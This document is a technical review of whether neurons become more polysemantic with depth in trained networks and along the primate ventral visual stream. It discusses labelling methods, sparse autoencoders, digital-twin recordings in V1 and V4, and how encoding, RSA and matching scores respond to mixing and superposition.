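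| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (layers 5, 10, 20, 31) | 5.05 (0.51) | 5.53 (0.39) | 4.70 (0.52) | 4.48 (0.41) |
| Gemma 2 2B (layers 5, 9, 18, 25) | 2.48 (0.66) | 2.49 (0.62) | 2.22 (0.62) | 2.32 (0.55) |
| Qwen3 4B (layers 5, 9, 18, 25) | 2.29 (0.59) | 2.37 (0.57) | 2.26 (0.56) | 2.42 (0.57) |

Liu and colleagues describe neurons as increasingly abstract and polysemantic in deeper layers, but their concept counts don't support this. The number of concepts is lower in the latest layer than in the earliest for Llama and Gemma, and only slightly higher for Qwen. Gemma's explanation score also falls, so its late neurons seem harder to describe but not more polysemantic.

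Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer, rather than a random sample. This would exclude neurons that respond only to rare phrases, the kind Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers.

The count also doesn't show whether the concepts are unrelated. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the method produced six descriptions, including the symbol # in Python comments, the start of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code. A person might reasonably group most of these under a single concept, code. A layer with more specialised neurons could get a higher count just because GPT-4o has more details to list.

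### How settings can create a trend

A method's results depend on the number of clusters. When Kopf and colleagues used more clusters for GPT-2 XL, the best description per neuron became more accurate, but average accuracy fell. They measured accuracy as the AUROC for distinguishing text that fits the description from random text.

| Clusters per neuron | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
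| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Using more clusters isolates narrower patterns but also splits coherent ones, and no single number is right for every layer. If early neurons each have two patterns and late ones have six, using five clusters would split the early neurons' patterns and merge some of the late neurons', which would hide part of a real rise in patterns per neuron.

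Looking only at the strongest activations can hide polysemanticity. Suppose a unit's second concept supplies 5% of its strong examples. A labeller who sees 20 of them has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none from that concept. If second concepts are weaker in some layers than in others, the same labeller will find different amounts of polysemanticity across layers. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of activations and PRISM the top 1%, so both leave out a unit's moderate responses. When Kopf and colleagues separately tested descriptions across the whole range of activations, the descriptions scored about as well for the top quarter as in their standard setup, and worse for the lower quarters.

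Autoencoders add the problem of feature splitting. In a larger dictionary, a single entry for the word "stop" may split into separate entries for "don't stop" and "won't stop". Each entry looks more monosemantic, although the model is the same. Suppose one layer has 10,000 features and another has 100,000, and each gets a dictionary of 32,768 entries. The first dictionary has room to split every feature in three, while the second must merge features or leave them out. The second layer's entries would then look more polysemantic, but giving that layer a larger dictionary might remove the difference. How monosemantic a layer looks therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size relative to the layer's number of features, which nobody knows in advance.

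Splitting also makes explanation scores too generous. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes a widely used scoring tool, points out that the common tests mainly reward recall, or covering the examples that activate the feature. Random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, especially for more specific features. If a feature fires only on "don't stop" and the explanation says "the word stop", every positive example fits. If "stop" occurs in one passage in 2,000, the expected number among 100 random counterexamples is 0.05, so the test will almost never reveal that the explanation is too broad. Layers whose features depend on context would therefore look easier to explain than they are.

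### Checks for a depth comparison

None of the depth comparisons described so far passes all of the following checks, although each is feasible with existing tools.

1. Use several labellers at every layer and report them separately. In vision, these could be a concept list, a similarity model and people. Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index shows the risk of relying on one, since two text encoders barely agreed on which channels had distinct labels. In language models, at least one score should measure a feature's effect on the output.
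2. Repeat the entire measurement on an untrained network of the same design. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, re-randomising the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model than the original initialisation did, probably because it preserves the size of the weights. A study should therefore include both kinds of random network, and retrain any autoencoder on each.
3. Calculate a null for every layer. A shuffled explanation shows how much of a score has nothing to do with the explanation, and so does the best rule that ignores explanations altogether, as Chen recommends. For single units, randomly rotated axes show how much depends on the basis. In image networks, random crops of the same size are also necessary. One null for the whole network is not enough, because the null itself may change with depth.
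4. Test moderate activations as well as the strongest. Researchers could divide each unit's activation range into ten equal parts, sample the same number of inputs from each, and report how well the descriptions predict the activations in every part. This could reveal a second concept that never appears among the top examples.
5. Vary the cluster count and the dictionary size, and check that the trend keeps its direction. The metric itself also needs testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 18 metrics into one mathematical framework and proposes two sanity checks for them, a Missing Labels Test and an Extra Labels Test. A metric that can't detect missing or extra labels may give equally good scores to a narrow early feature and a vaguely described late one.

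## Does entanglement grow along the visual cortex?

Recordings from single neurons do not show that entanglement grows along the ventral stream. From V4 to IT, objects become easier to tell apart, while the average neuron responds to the same share of natural images. From V1 to V4, the share of neurons that respond in opposite directions to two different features is similar or slightly higher. Each of these comparisons covers only two areas, and no published study appears to have applied the same measure of polysemanticity to all of V1, V2, V4 and IT.

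### Selectivity and tolerance

Neuroscientists usually describe the ventral stream in terms of selectivity and tolerance. A selective neuron responds to a particular combination of features and much less to the same features rearranged. A tolerant neuron keeps its preferences when an object moves, changes size or appears against a new background.

*Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2010) compared how well populations of neurons in V4 and IT tell images apart. Both did about equally well on natural images, but scrambling the images in a controlled way affected IT much more, which suggests that IT neurons depend on conjunctions of features. IT also distinguished objects better across changes in position, size and context. Its neurons responded less to these changes, partly because their receptive fields are larger, and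 their ranking of preferred objects stayed more consistent within the receptive field. Category entanglement therefore falls from V4 to IT, as it does towards the output of an image classifier.

Receptive-field size also complicates this comparison. In both areas, a neuron's sensitivity to scrambling was proportional to the size of its field, so IT neurons may combine more features mainly because their fields cover more of the image.

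*Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2012) found that in both V4 and IT, about 10% of natural images drove the average neuron to more than half of its highest observed firing rate. Greater selectivity alone would lower this percentage in IT, but the paper argues that greater tolerance offsets it. For example, suppose a V4 neuron needs one feature in one position, and 10% of images have it there. An IT neuron that needs two such features together would respond to only 1% of images, if the features are independent. But if it accepts the pair in any of ten positions, it responds to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of them, or about 9.6%.

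Breadth of tuning doesn't show whether a neuron is polysemantic, since a neuron that responds to 10% of images may represent one broad feature or several narrow ones. But the result bears on the argument that abstract features are rarer and so favour superposition. If IT features were rarer than V4 features and IT neurons were just as active, each IT neuron would have to respond to more features. Tolerance to position and size removes the need for this, because a feature that can appear in many positions and sizes occurs in more images and so need not be rarer.

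It is less clear how selectivity and tolerance are related within IT. In some recordings, highly selective neurons usually had low tolerance, however researchers measured either property. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* instead reports a positive correlation. The definition of tolerance may explain part of the conflict. In that paper, a neuron counts as tolerant if it keeps its shape preferences across changes in size, position and orientation, even if its firing rate drops.

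*Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* applied a single decoding method to four visual areas in rats. The decoder was trained to distinguish objects in some views, then tested on new views. It did best with neurons from LL, the most lateral area, usually followed by LI, and worst with V1 and LM. LL's advantage over V1 and LM was significant for changes in position, size and rotation. This is good evidence that category entanglement falls along a visual pathway, but it does not show how many features each neuron responds to.

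### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several aspects of a task at once. The best-known examples come from the prefrontal cortex, which lies beyond the ventral stream and supports memory and decisions. Researchers analysed 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember which two of four objects they had seen and in what order. The monkeys then either recognised the sequence or reproduced it with eye movements. The first object, the second object and the type of test give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations of these three variables. For example, a neuron could respond to a particular object shown first, but more strongly when the test was recognition.

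Mixing features lets a linear readout compute new functions only if the mixing is non-linear. The rotated two-neuron code mixes features a and b linearly, so no straight line could separate the inputs with exactly one feature from the rest. A third neuron with activation ab, which fires only when both features are present, makes this possible. The readout can then subtract twice the new neuron from √2 times neuron 1 to get a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

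This advantage was large in the prefrontal recordings. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups, and a linear readout can make all of them only if the activity patterns span 24 dimensions. When the researchers enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons, its activity spanned all 24. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task spanned fewer than eight dimensions, which allows fewer than 256 groupings. The recorded activity also spanned fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

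Non-linear mixing also makes features less abstract. In the code with the third neuron, the direction of a is (0.71, 0.71, 0) when b is absent and (0.71, 0.71, 1) when b is present, so the abstraction score α of Yang and colleagues falls from 1 to 0.71. If the separation s stays at 2, a classifier for a trained on inputs without b would misclassify about 8% of inputs with b, instead of 2%.

Prefrontal neurons do not always mix features non-linearly. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* describes neurons whose responses to location and reward mostly combined as a simple sum. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two macaques learned that reward depended on a combination of colour and shape, the same "exactly one of two" rule as above. The dimensionality of prefrontal activity fell as they learned, although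 the task requires some non-linear mixing. These results concern memory and reward in one region, so they can't be used as the endpoint of a trend that starts in V1.

### Neurons with two preferences

Some visual neurons combine features more simply, firing more for one and less for another. Neuroscientists call this dual-feature selectivity. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) builds on recordings that show it in both V1 and V4. They include 453 neurons from V1 and 394 from V4, each set from two macaques, which saw 7,500 to 15,000 different natural images per session.

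Researchers cannot record the same neuron while an animal looks at a million photographs, so the researchers in this study trained models, known as digital twins, to predict the neurons' responses. The models pass an image through part of a network trained on image classification, and a small readout for each neuron turns the activations into a predicted firing rate. The researchers kept the neurons whose predicted and measured average responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4, which left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin.

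Neurons in both areas ranged from sparse to non-sparse. A sparse neuron stays near its resting rate for most images and responds strongly to a few. A non-sparse neuron has a higher resting rate, and images move its activity both up and down. The researchers called a neuron non-sparse if the skewness of its responses was below 2. Skewness is high when a few images produce much stronger activity than the rest.

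For non-sparse neurons, the images that lowered activity most were about as similar to one another as the images that raised it most, according to DreamSim, the similarity model that Zimmermann and colleagues used on network units. In V4, the images within each set were more alike than random images for all 168 non-sparse neurons. In V1, this was true of the most activating images for 293 of 315 neurons and of the least activating images for 281. The features that suppressed V4 neurons included particular contours, colour combinations and textures, and had no consistent relation to the features that excited them. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is) and texture, whereas the standard model of a V1 simple cell predicts that they differ only in the position of light and dark bands.

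*A Tale of Two Tails* reports that direct recordings from macaque V4 confirmed such "anti-preferred" images, and that both preferred and anti-preferred images were needed to predict a neuron's tuning. The pattern also appears in mouse V1 and two areas beyond it.

Whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends on whether a fall in activity counts as a response, as it did for the rotated code. If it does, a large majority of the modelled neurons in both areas may be polysemantic. In the original analysis, 71% of the neurons in V1 and 82% of those in V4 were non-sparse. Lad and colleagues, using the same recordings, count 78% and 81%. The areas therefore differ by 3 to 11 percentage points, and even 11 points is small compared with the overall share.

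The two preferences are also far from a complete description. For non-sparse V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the most and least activating images explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses, compared with 4% for similarity to random images. The remaining variance could reflect other features or finer details of the same two. We can conclude little about V1 from this analysis, since DreamSim captures the simple features of V1 less well.

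### Descriptions in words

Lad and colleagues tested whether short descriptions can capture what these neurons respond to. Their procedure resembles the automatic labelling of network units, but it tests each description by making new images from it:

1. Find the 15 photographs that the digital twin predicts will activate the neuron most, and the 15 that will activate it least. For neurons without a raised resting rate, use only the first set.
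2. Have a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, describe each photograph in detail, then summarise what each set has in common.
3. Turn the summary into prompts for an image generator, Imagen 4.0.
4. Try different rotations, sizes and positions of each new image, and ask the twin how the neuron would respond.

A description of what excites the neuron passes if the neuron's best new image produces a stronger response than 95% of natural images. For suppression, the response must be among the lowest 5%. As a baseline, Lad and colleagues put random photographs through the same search over rotation, size and position.

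| Area and description | Neurons | Pass at 5% | Random images at 5% | Pass at 1% | Random images at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, excites | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, excites | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppresses | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| V4, suppresses | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

The V1 descriptions mostly involve oriented edges, spatial frequency and contrast, which physiologists already knew V1 neurons respond to. The V4 descriptions combine form, colour and texture, and one neuron preferred round, glossy, eye-like shapes. So the preferred features become more complex from V1 to V4, but the share of neurons with a working description of what excites them stays the same.

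The descriptions of what suppresses a neuron work much better in V4 than in V1, but this does not mean that V1 neurons are more entangled. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different images may suppress a V1 neuron, so one description can't cover them all, and that it is hard to specify an exact orientation or spatial frequency in words. The second problem resembles the bias of network labels towards later layers.

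A neuron can also pass this test and still be polysemantic, because the test shows only that a described feature is enough to drive the neuron, not that no other feature does. The description comes from the top 15 of 1.2 million photographs, so it can miss features that produce moderate responses. Only the best new image has to succeed, so a neuron that responded to both eyes and brickwork would pass with a description that mentioned only eyes.

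### Clearer directions than single neurons

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for directions in activation space that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They scored each neuron or direction by how similar its five most activating images are to one another. They found candidate directions by clustering images with similar activity patterns and taking the centre of each cluster. They ran an automated matching task like the one Zimmermann and colleagues later used, and also tried it with images from the middle of a neuron's response range.

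In an early stage of a ResNet-50, the cluster directions scored higher than single units and also higher than the entries of a sparse autoencoder. The gap between directions and units also appeared in untrained networks. They then repeated the analysis on recordings from the brain:

- In macaque IT, they used responses from 449 recording sites to 1,379 images of faces and objects. The clusters corresponded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, and the gain over single sites was at least as large as in the network.
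- In a face-selective area of macaque IT, 159 neurons had responded to 2,100 images of faces. The cluster directions were again more interpretable. Other researchers had concluded from these neurons that single cells encode separate facial features, but the directions matched such features even better.
- In people, the measurements came from functional MRI, which records the combined activity of many neurons in each small cube of tissue, or voxel. The directions did better than single voxels in every visual area that Klindt and colleagues analysed in one participant.

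They interpret these results as a sign that the brain may use superposition. The evidence is indirect, because clearer directions exist even in the rotated code, which has no more features than neurons. Noise could also explain the results. A direction that pools 25 neurons with independent noise has one fifth the noise of a single neuron, so its top images would look more consistent even if every neuron were monosemantic.

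Noise can have a large effect on such comparisons. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet the same 362 simple shapes that physiologists had shown to V4 neurons, and measured how well a preference for a certain boundary curvature explained the responses of each unit or neuron. Most layers of AlexNet had a higher median score than V4, but after correction for the variability of the neurons' responses, V4 had a higher median than every layer.

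The MRI data cover the visual areas from V1 to the face areas with one method, but the trend with depth depends on how similarity is measured, as it does for network units. The advantage of directions over voxels tended to be larger in early areas such as V1 when Klindt and colleagues scored similarity by colour, and larger in late areas such as the fusiform face area when they scored it by category label. Voxels would look mixed even if each neuron inside them responded to only one feature.

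Few researchers have yet applied sparse autoencoders to neural recordings, and the available examples do not show whether entanglement grows along the visual cortex. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) adds one to a transformer that decodes activity from mouse visual cortex, so the dictionary describes the transformer's activations and not the neurons directly. *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) builds a dictionary from a language model's representations and uses it to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. It predicts as well as the usual dense features and shows which concepts a voxel responds to. But those concepts come from the language model's representations, so the result can't show how entangled the voxel's own signal is. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes automated tests for comparing the interpretability of neural representations, which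 could help standardise such work.

### Limits of the recordings

The digital-twin studies keep only the neurons that the twins predict well, which were almost all recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. The excluded neurons may have been noisier, or they may respond to features that the image network does not represent. If we count them as failures, the share of V4 neurons with a working description of what excites them drops from 96% to 50%. In V1 the share would be between 81% and 94%, because the original analysis and Lad and colleagues report different figures for how many recorded neurons were kept. The excluded neurons could therefore hide a real rise in polysemanticity from V1 to V4.

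The researchers also centred the images on the recorded neurons' receptive fields, and Lad and colleagues then searched for the best position and size for each neuron. This reduces the bias that whole-image displays have against early network units, but it leaves out features that matter only in the wider surroundings. The V1 monkeys saw grey images and the V4 monkeys saw colour ones, so part of the difference between the two sets of descriptions comes from the experiment.

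Lad and colleagues tested all their new images on the digital twins, not on monkeys. The image network behind the V4 twin, the language model and the image generator all learned from similar photographs, so their outputs may match one another better than they match the neurons' responses. Experiments on living animals support part of the approach. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) generated the best image for each of 55 V4 neurons in one macaque and showed it to the animal the same day. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the best of 5,000 natural images. However, Willeke and colleagues chose the neurons that the model predicted best and tested only what excites a neuron.

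The single-neuron comparisons above all omit V2, and the digital-twin studies omit IT. The data for a fuller comparison now exist. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* describes how 8,794 units (single neurons or small groups of neurons) in V1, V2 and V4 of two macaques responded to the same 1,000 natural images. Earlier recordings in the same project cover IT. The first analyses examine response timing and the similarity structure of each area, but not polysemanticity.

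A thousand images could easily miss a second feature that appears in only one image in a thousand. To compare the number of features per neuron across the four areas, researchers would probably need a digital twin for each area, all built on the same image network, and a correction for noise.

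## What do layer-by-area comparisons of models and cortex show?

Early layers of trained image networks tend to match V1 best, and later layers tend to match V4 and IT best. This order remains when researchers control for receptive-field size, so it is fair evidence that features become more complex along the ventral stream. However, these comparisons are poor evidence about whether a layer's units are polysemantic, because mixing the units together leaves the usual scores unchanged or nearly unchanged. A layer of monosemantic units can score the same as a layer of polysemantic ones.

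### Two ways to compare a layer with an area

An encoding model predicts a brain recording from a layer's activations. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network, then fit a regression for each recorded neuron:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + c

where xᵢ is the activation of unit i. They choose the weights on one set of images and measure the correlation r between predicted and actual responses on another set. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve for each brain area, and the peak of the curve marks the area's best-matching layer.

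A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model can't reach r = 1. Many studies therefore divide r by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest r that the noise allows.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a layer with a brain area without fitting any weights. For each pair of images in a set, researchers measure how different the two activation vectors are in the layer and how different the two response patterns are in the brain area. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. With 100 images, each list has 4,950 entries, one per pair.

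### The classic result

The standard reference is a macaque study by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. Of the many candidate networks, those that categorised objects better also predicted IT neurons better. In a high-performing network that was not trained on neural data, the top layer predicted IT and the intermediate layers predicted V4. Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) reported a similar order in human fMRI. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes their result as lower layers of AlexNet matching V1 to V3, and deeper layers matching V4 and the lateral occipital cortex.

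These matches can be strong. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that macaque V4 recordings best matched the third pooling layer of a classifier, with a noise-corrected r of 0.95. IT recordings matched a convolutional layer two blocks later, with an r of 0.88. The corrected V4 scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, so some were probably above 1, which can happen when the estimated noise ceiling is too low.

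### Fitting the image size

Receptive fields grow along both the ventral stream and a convolutional network, so V4 could match a deep layer simply because both have large fields. The result also depends on how many pixels the researcher uses for the animal's view. A unit at the end of layer1 in a standard ResNet-50 has a 35-pixel field. If the central 12 degrees of the view fill a 224-pixel image, that unit covers 1.9 degrees, while a V4 field covers about 8. If the same 12 degrees fill only 56 pixels, the unit covers 7.5 degrees, and layer1 becomes a candidate for the best match to V4.

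Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, therefore also tuned the image size, using images held out from fitting the regression. Their encoding model read each layer at only one position, so the regression could not enlarge a unit's receptive field by pooling over positions. They recorded from two macaques viewing thousands of greyscale photographs and scored predictions for 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4. The models were 23 versions of ResNet-50, trained on the same images for different tasks, such as classifying scenes, estimating depth or finding edges.

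With the image size fitted, V1 still matched an early layer (the first block of layer1) and V4 usually matched a deeper one, so growing receptive fields can't fully explain the difference. Depth alone doesn't explain it either, because V1 and V4 matched the same layer in an untrained ResNet-50 and in the networks trained on edges, jigsaw puzzles and vanishing points.

The control is incomplete. Shrinking the image lets a layer1 unit cover a whole V4 field, but that field then spans only 35 pixels. If a V4 neuron depends on fine detail across a wide area, a deeper layer will still have an advantage because its field spans more pixels.

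The V4 match was also much weaker than the V1 match. The best network for V1 reached r = 0.69, or about 50% of the explainable variance, and the best for V4 reached 0.41, or about 12.5%. The V4 score is far below the 0.95 in the lesion study, although both concern macaque V4. The studies used different recordings, images and corrections, so comparing layers within a study is safer than comparing scores between studies.

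The choice of training task mattered more for V4 than for V1. In V4, the lowest-scoring of the four task groups, simple two-dimensional tasks such as edge detection, closed only 16% of the gap between the untrained network and the best group. In V1, every group closed at least 74%. V4 neurons thus seem to resemble networks trained to recognise objects and scenes more closely, while many kinds of training produce features that resemble those in V1.

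### Texture responses in V2

V2 neurons respond more to natural textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies, whereas V1 neurons hardly distinguish the two. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, looked for this difference in AlexNet. They used 225 synthetic textures from 15 families and 225 matched noise images, and measured each unit's preference with the index

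M = (r_texture − r_noise)/(r_texture + r_noise)

A unit with an average response of 12 to textures and 8 to noise has a modulation index (M) of 0.2. The average index was higher in the network's second layer than in its first, just as it is higher in V2 than in V1. When Laskar and colleagues selected the units that best fitted the recordings, the match with V2 first appeared in the second layer, after the ReLU. It improved after pooling and was modestly better in higher layers. The match was worse with random weights, so learning contributes to it.

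They scaled the textures so that the model's receptive fields were the same size as the neurons'. This makes each layer comparable with its corresponding cortical area, but it does not separate the effect of depth from that of field size, because V2 fields are also larger than V1 fields. A unit with a larger field covers more of a texture, so it has more of the texture's statistics to respond to.

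### A correct order with an incomplete match

Model layers and cortical areas can line up in the right order even when the match between them is weak. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with fMRI from people who viewed eight categories of object, such as cars, cats and faces. For each participant, they found the layer that best matched each of six areas, from V1 to two object areas that researchers regard as the human counterpart of IT, and tested whether the layer number rose along the six areas. With unaltered photographs, it rose reliably for 10 of the 14 networks in one experiment and 13 in another.

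The networks did less well when judged by the size of the match. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam divided each layer's correlation with an area by the correlation between participants' brains, then squared the result. For example, if the layer reaches 0.6 and the participants reach 0.8, the layer accounts for 56% of the structure that people share. In one experiment, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 accounted for essentially all of this shared structure in lower areas, but no network did in the two object areas. For unfamiliar artificial objects, none did even in the lower areas. The later layers therefore match the higher areas better than the early layers do, but still miss part of what those areas represent.

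The order may also depend partly on how the networks are trained. In one experiment, researchers trained networks directly on human fMRI responses to natural scenes instead of on a visual task. A single network trained on V1 to V4 together showed the usual order. But when a separate network was trained on each area, the lower half of the layers contributed most to the predictions for every area, including V4, and the predictions were at least as accurate as the single network's. V4 can thus be modelled without using deeper layers than V1 needs, so the layer of a classifier that best matches an area depends on the classifier as well as on the area.

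Even untrained networks can match cortex to some extent, because an encoding model fits a weight for every unit and a large set of random filters contains many combinations of local contrast that a regression can use. Cadena and colleagues found that most trained networks clearly beat the untrained one in both areas, but the networks trained on edges and on two-dimensional keypoints did not beat it for V4. They note that earlier work on mouse visual cortex found no such advantage for training. A match is therefore evidence about learned features only to the extent that it exceeds the match of the same network with random weights.

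### Comparisons with transformers

Vision transformers can help test the receptive-field explanation because their theoretical receptive fields don't grow with depth. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared every layer of 37 vision and language transformers with high-resolution fMRI from eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes. Early visual cortex best matched the shallowest layers of the vision models. A lateral region that responds to bodies and movement matched the deepest layers. A region on the underside of the brain that responds to the layout of scenes matched a broad range of layers about equally well. The early-to-late order therefore doesn't require theoretical fields to grow, though effective fields may still grow with depth in these models.

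The language models, which read captions of the same scenes, showed no such progression. They matched only the lateral region and its surroundings. The match was already present at the first layer, then rose and levelled off, and its strength at the first layer predicted its final level almost perfectly (r = 0.97). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla point out that a caption is already an abstract description, so a language model has no visual hierarchy to go through.

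Baghel and colleagues found a different profile in electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG). They tested every layer of six convolutional networks and two vision transformers on recordings from ten people. All six convolutional networks predicted the signal best at an early or intermediate stage and worse near the output. This was true even of CORnet-S, whose designers labelled its stages V1, V2, V4 and IT. Its V2 stage predicted the signal best (r = 0.636), and its IT stage was clearly weaker.

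This is not strong evidence against the classic result, because each electrode picks up activity from many areas at once, so the method can't assign layers to areas. Each layer's score was also its highest correlation at any point in time, and the highest correlations came 60 to 150 milliseconds after the image appeared, when early visual processing dominates the signal.

The transformers kept more of their accuracy in late layers, but the comparison depended on which activations were used in the regression. The best block of the DINOv2 transformer reached r = 0.448 with only the summary token, which is the usual choice, and 0.660 with all the image patches included. That difference was larger than the differences among the convolutional networks, whose peaks all lay between 0.636 and 0.654.

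### Linear mixing leaves the encoding score unchanged

None of these results shows how many features a unit responds to. Let X be a table of a layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let M be any invertible matrix. The layer XM contains mixtures of the original units. For any regression weights w,

Xw = X(MM⁻¹)w
   = (XM)(M⁻¹w)

Any prediction made from the original layer with weights w can also be made from the mixed layer with weights M⁻¹w. The reverse is also true, so the best achievable score is the same for both layers. M can be a rotation that turns a layer of monosemantic units into one where every unit is polysemantic.

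The rotated two-neuron code is a small example. Suppose a V4 neuron fires at a rate of 2a, where a is the value of a feature. A layer with one unit for a and another for b predicts this rate with regression weights 2 and 0. In the rotated code, weights √2 and √2 give the same prediction because b cancels in the weighted sum.

Most studies add a penalty on the weights, which can make the score depend somewhat on the mixing. A penalty on the sum of squared weights doesn't change under rotation, and is 4 for both codes in the example. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights rises from 2 for the monosemantic code to about 2.83 for the mixed one, so it slightly favours the monosemantic layer. Cadena and colleagues used an absolute-weight penalty when they combined pairs of networks. The resulting difference in score is a side effect of the fitting and doesn't measure polysemanticity.

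The argument also applies to the cortex. If a layer predicts two neurons perfectly, it also predicts any weighted sum of them perfectly. An area of polysemantic neurons that mix features linearly is therefore as predictable as an area of monosemantic ones, apart from differences in noise.

RSA has a similar limitation. Rotating a layer's axes preserves the distance between any two activation vectors, so it doesn't change the RSA score, though stretching some directions more than others does.

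### One-to-one matching

A score that pairs single units with single units does depend on mixing. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, analysed scores that find the best pairing between the units of two systems and average the correlations of the pairs. Suppose each unit of one system represents one feature, while each unit of the other mixes n features equally. If the features are uncorrelated, a paired correlation is at most

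1/√n

If features are independent and have equal variance, a unit that mixes several of them equally has a limited correlation with a unit that encodes only one of them. The correlation is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. Two equally polysemantic systems can also score badly if they group the features differently. A unit that mixes features 1 and 2 has a correlation of only 0.5 with one that mixes features 2 and 3, even if both systems represent the same features.

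Pairs of toy models were trained from different random starting points to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two models in a pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a match better than 0.5. Replacing the neurons with the entries of a sparse autoencoder raised the one-to-one score sharply for the models with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it for the 8-neuron models, possibly because the two models represented few of the same features.

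In ResNet-50, the autoencoders lowered the score near the end of layer2, an intermediate layer, and raised it near the end of layer4. In a vision transformer, they raised it at both layers tested, more at layer 11 than at layer 5. Like Elhage and colleagues, Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have sparser features and therefore more superposition.

This is one of the few model-comparison results that bear directly on how entanglement changes with depth, and it suggests that entanglement rises. But it covers only two depths per network, and a gain does not prove superposition, since an autoencoder could also raise the one-to-one score of the rotated code. The autoencoders may also reconstruct one layer better than another, which would make the gains differ even if the layers were equally entangled. Longon and colleagues note that reconstruction errors may explain the lower score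 at the intermediate layer of ResNet-50.

### Superposition and similarity scores

The algebra for linear mixing works only if M is invertible. No matrix can reverse the compression in superposition, so it does affect encoding scores and RSA. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out by how much. They write a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists the values of n features and A has only m rows, with m smaller than n. The matrix G = AᵀA then contains the overlap between every pair of feature directions. If two systems represent the same uncorrelated features and a study uses many images, the RSA score is approximately

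Tr(G₁G₂)/√(Tr(G₁²)·Tr(G₂²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features themselves have dropped out of the formula, and only the way each system packs them remains. If each system packs its features in independent random directions, the score is about m/(m + n), or roughly m/n under heavy compression. Two systems that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions each would score only about 0.09. Linear regression falls in a similar way, and so does linear CKA, another widely used similarity score.

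The two codes from the first section give exact values. The table compares each with a layer that has one monosemantic unit per feature, assuming uncorrelated features of equal variance.

| Code | Variance of the monosemantic units that regression explains | RSA score | Average correlation of each neuron with its best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated code (two features, two neurons) | 100% | 1 | 0.71 |
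| 120-degree code (three features, two neurons) | 67% | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Only one-to-one matching detects the polysemantic units of the rotated code. All three scores fall for the 120-degree code, even though its features can be recovered when they appear one at a time.

Regression is also asymmetric. The monosemantic layer explains 100% of the variance in the 120-degree code, because each mixed neuron is a weighted sum of features. An encoding model predicts cortical responses from a network layer. Superposition in the network can therefore lower the score, but the score can be excellent whether or not there is superposition in the cortex.

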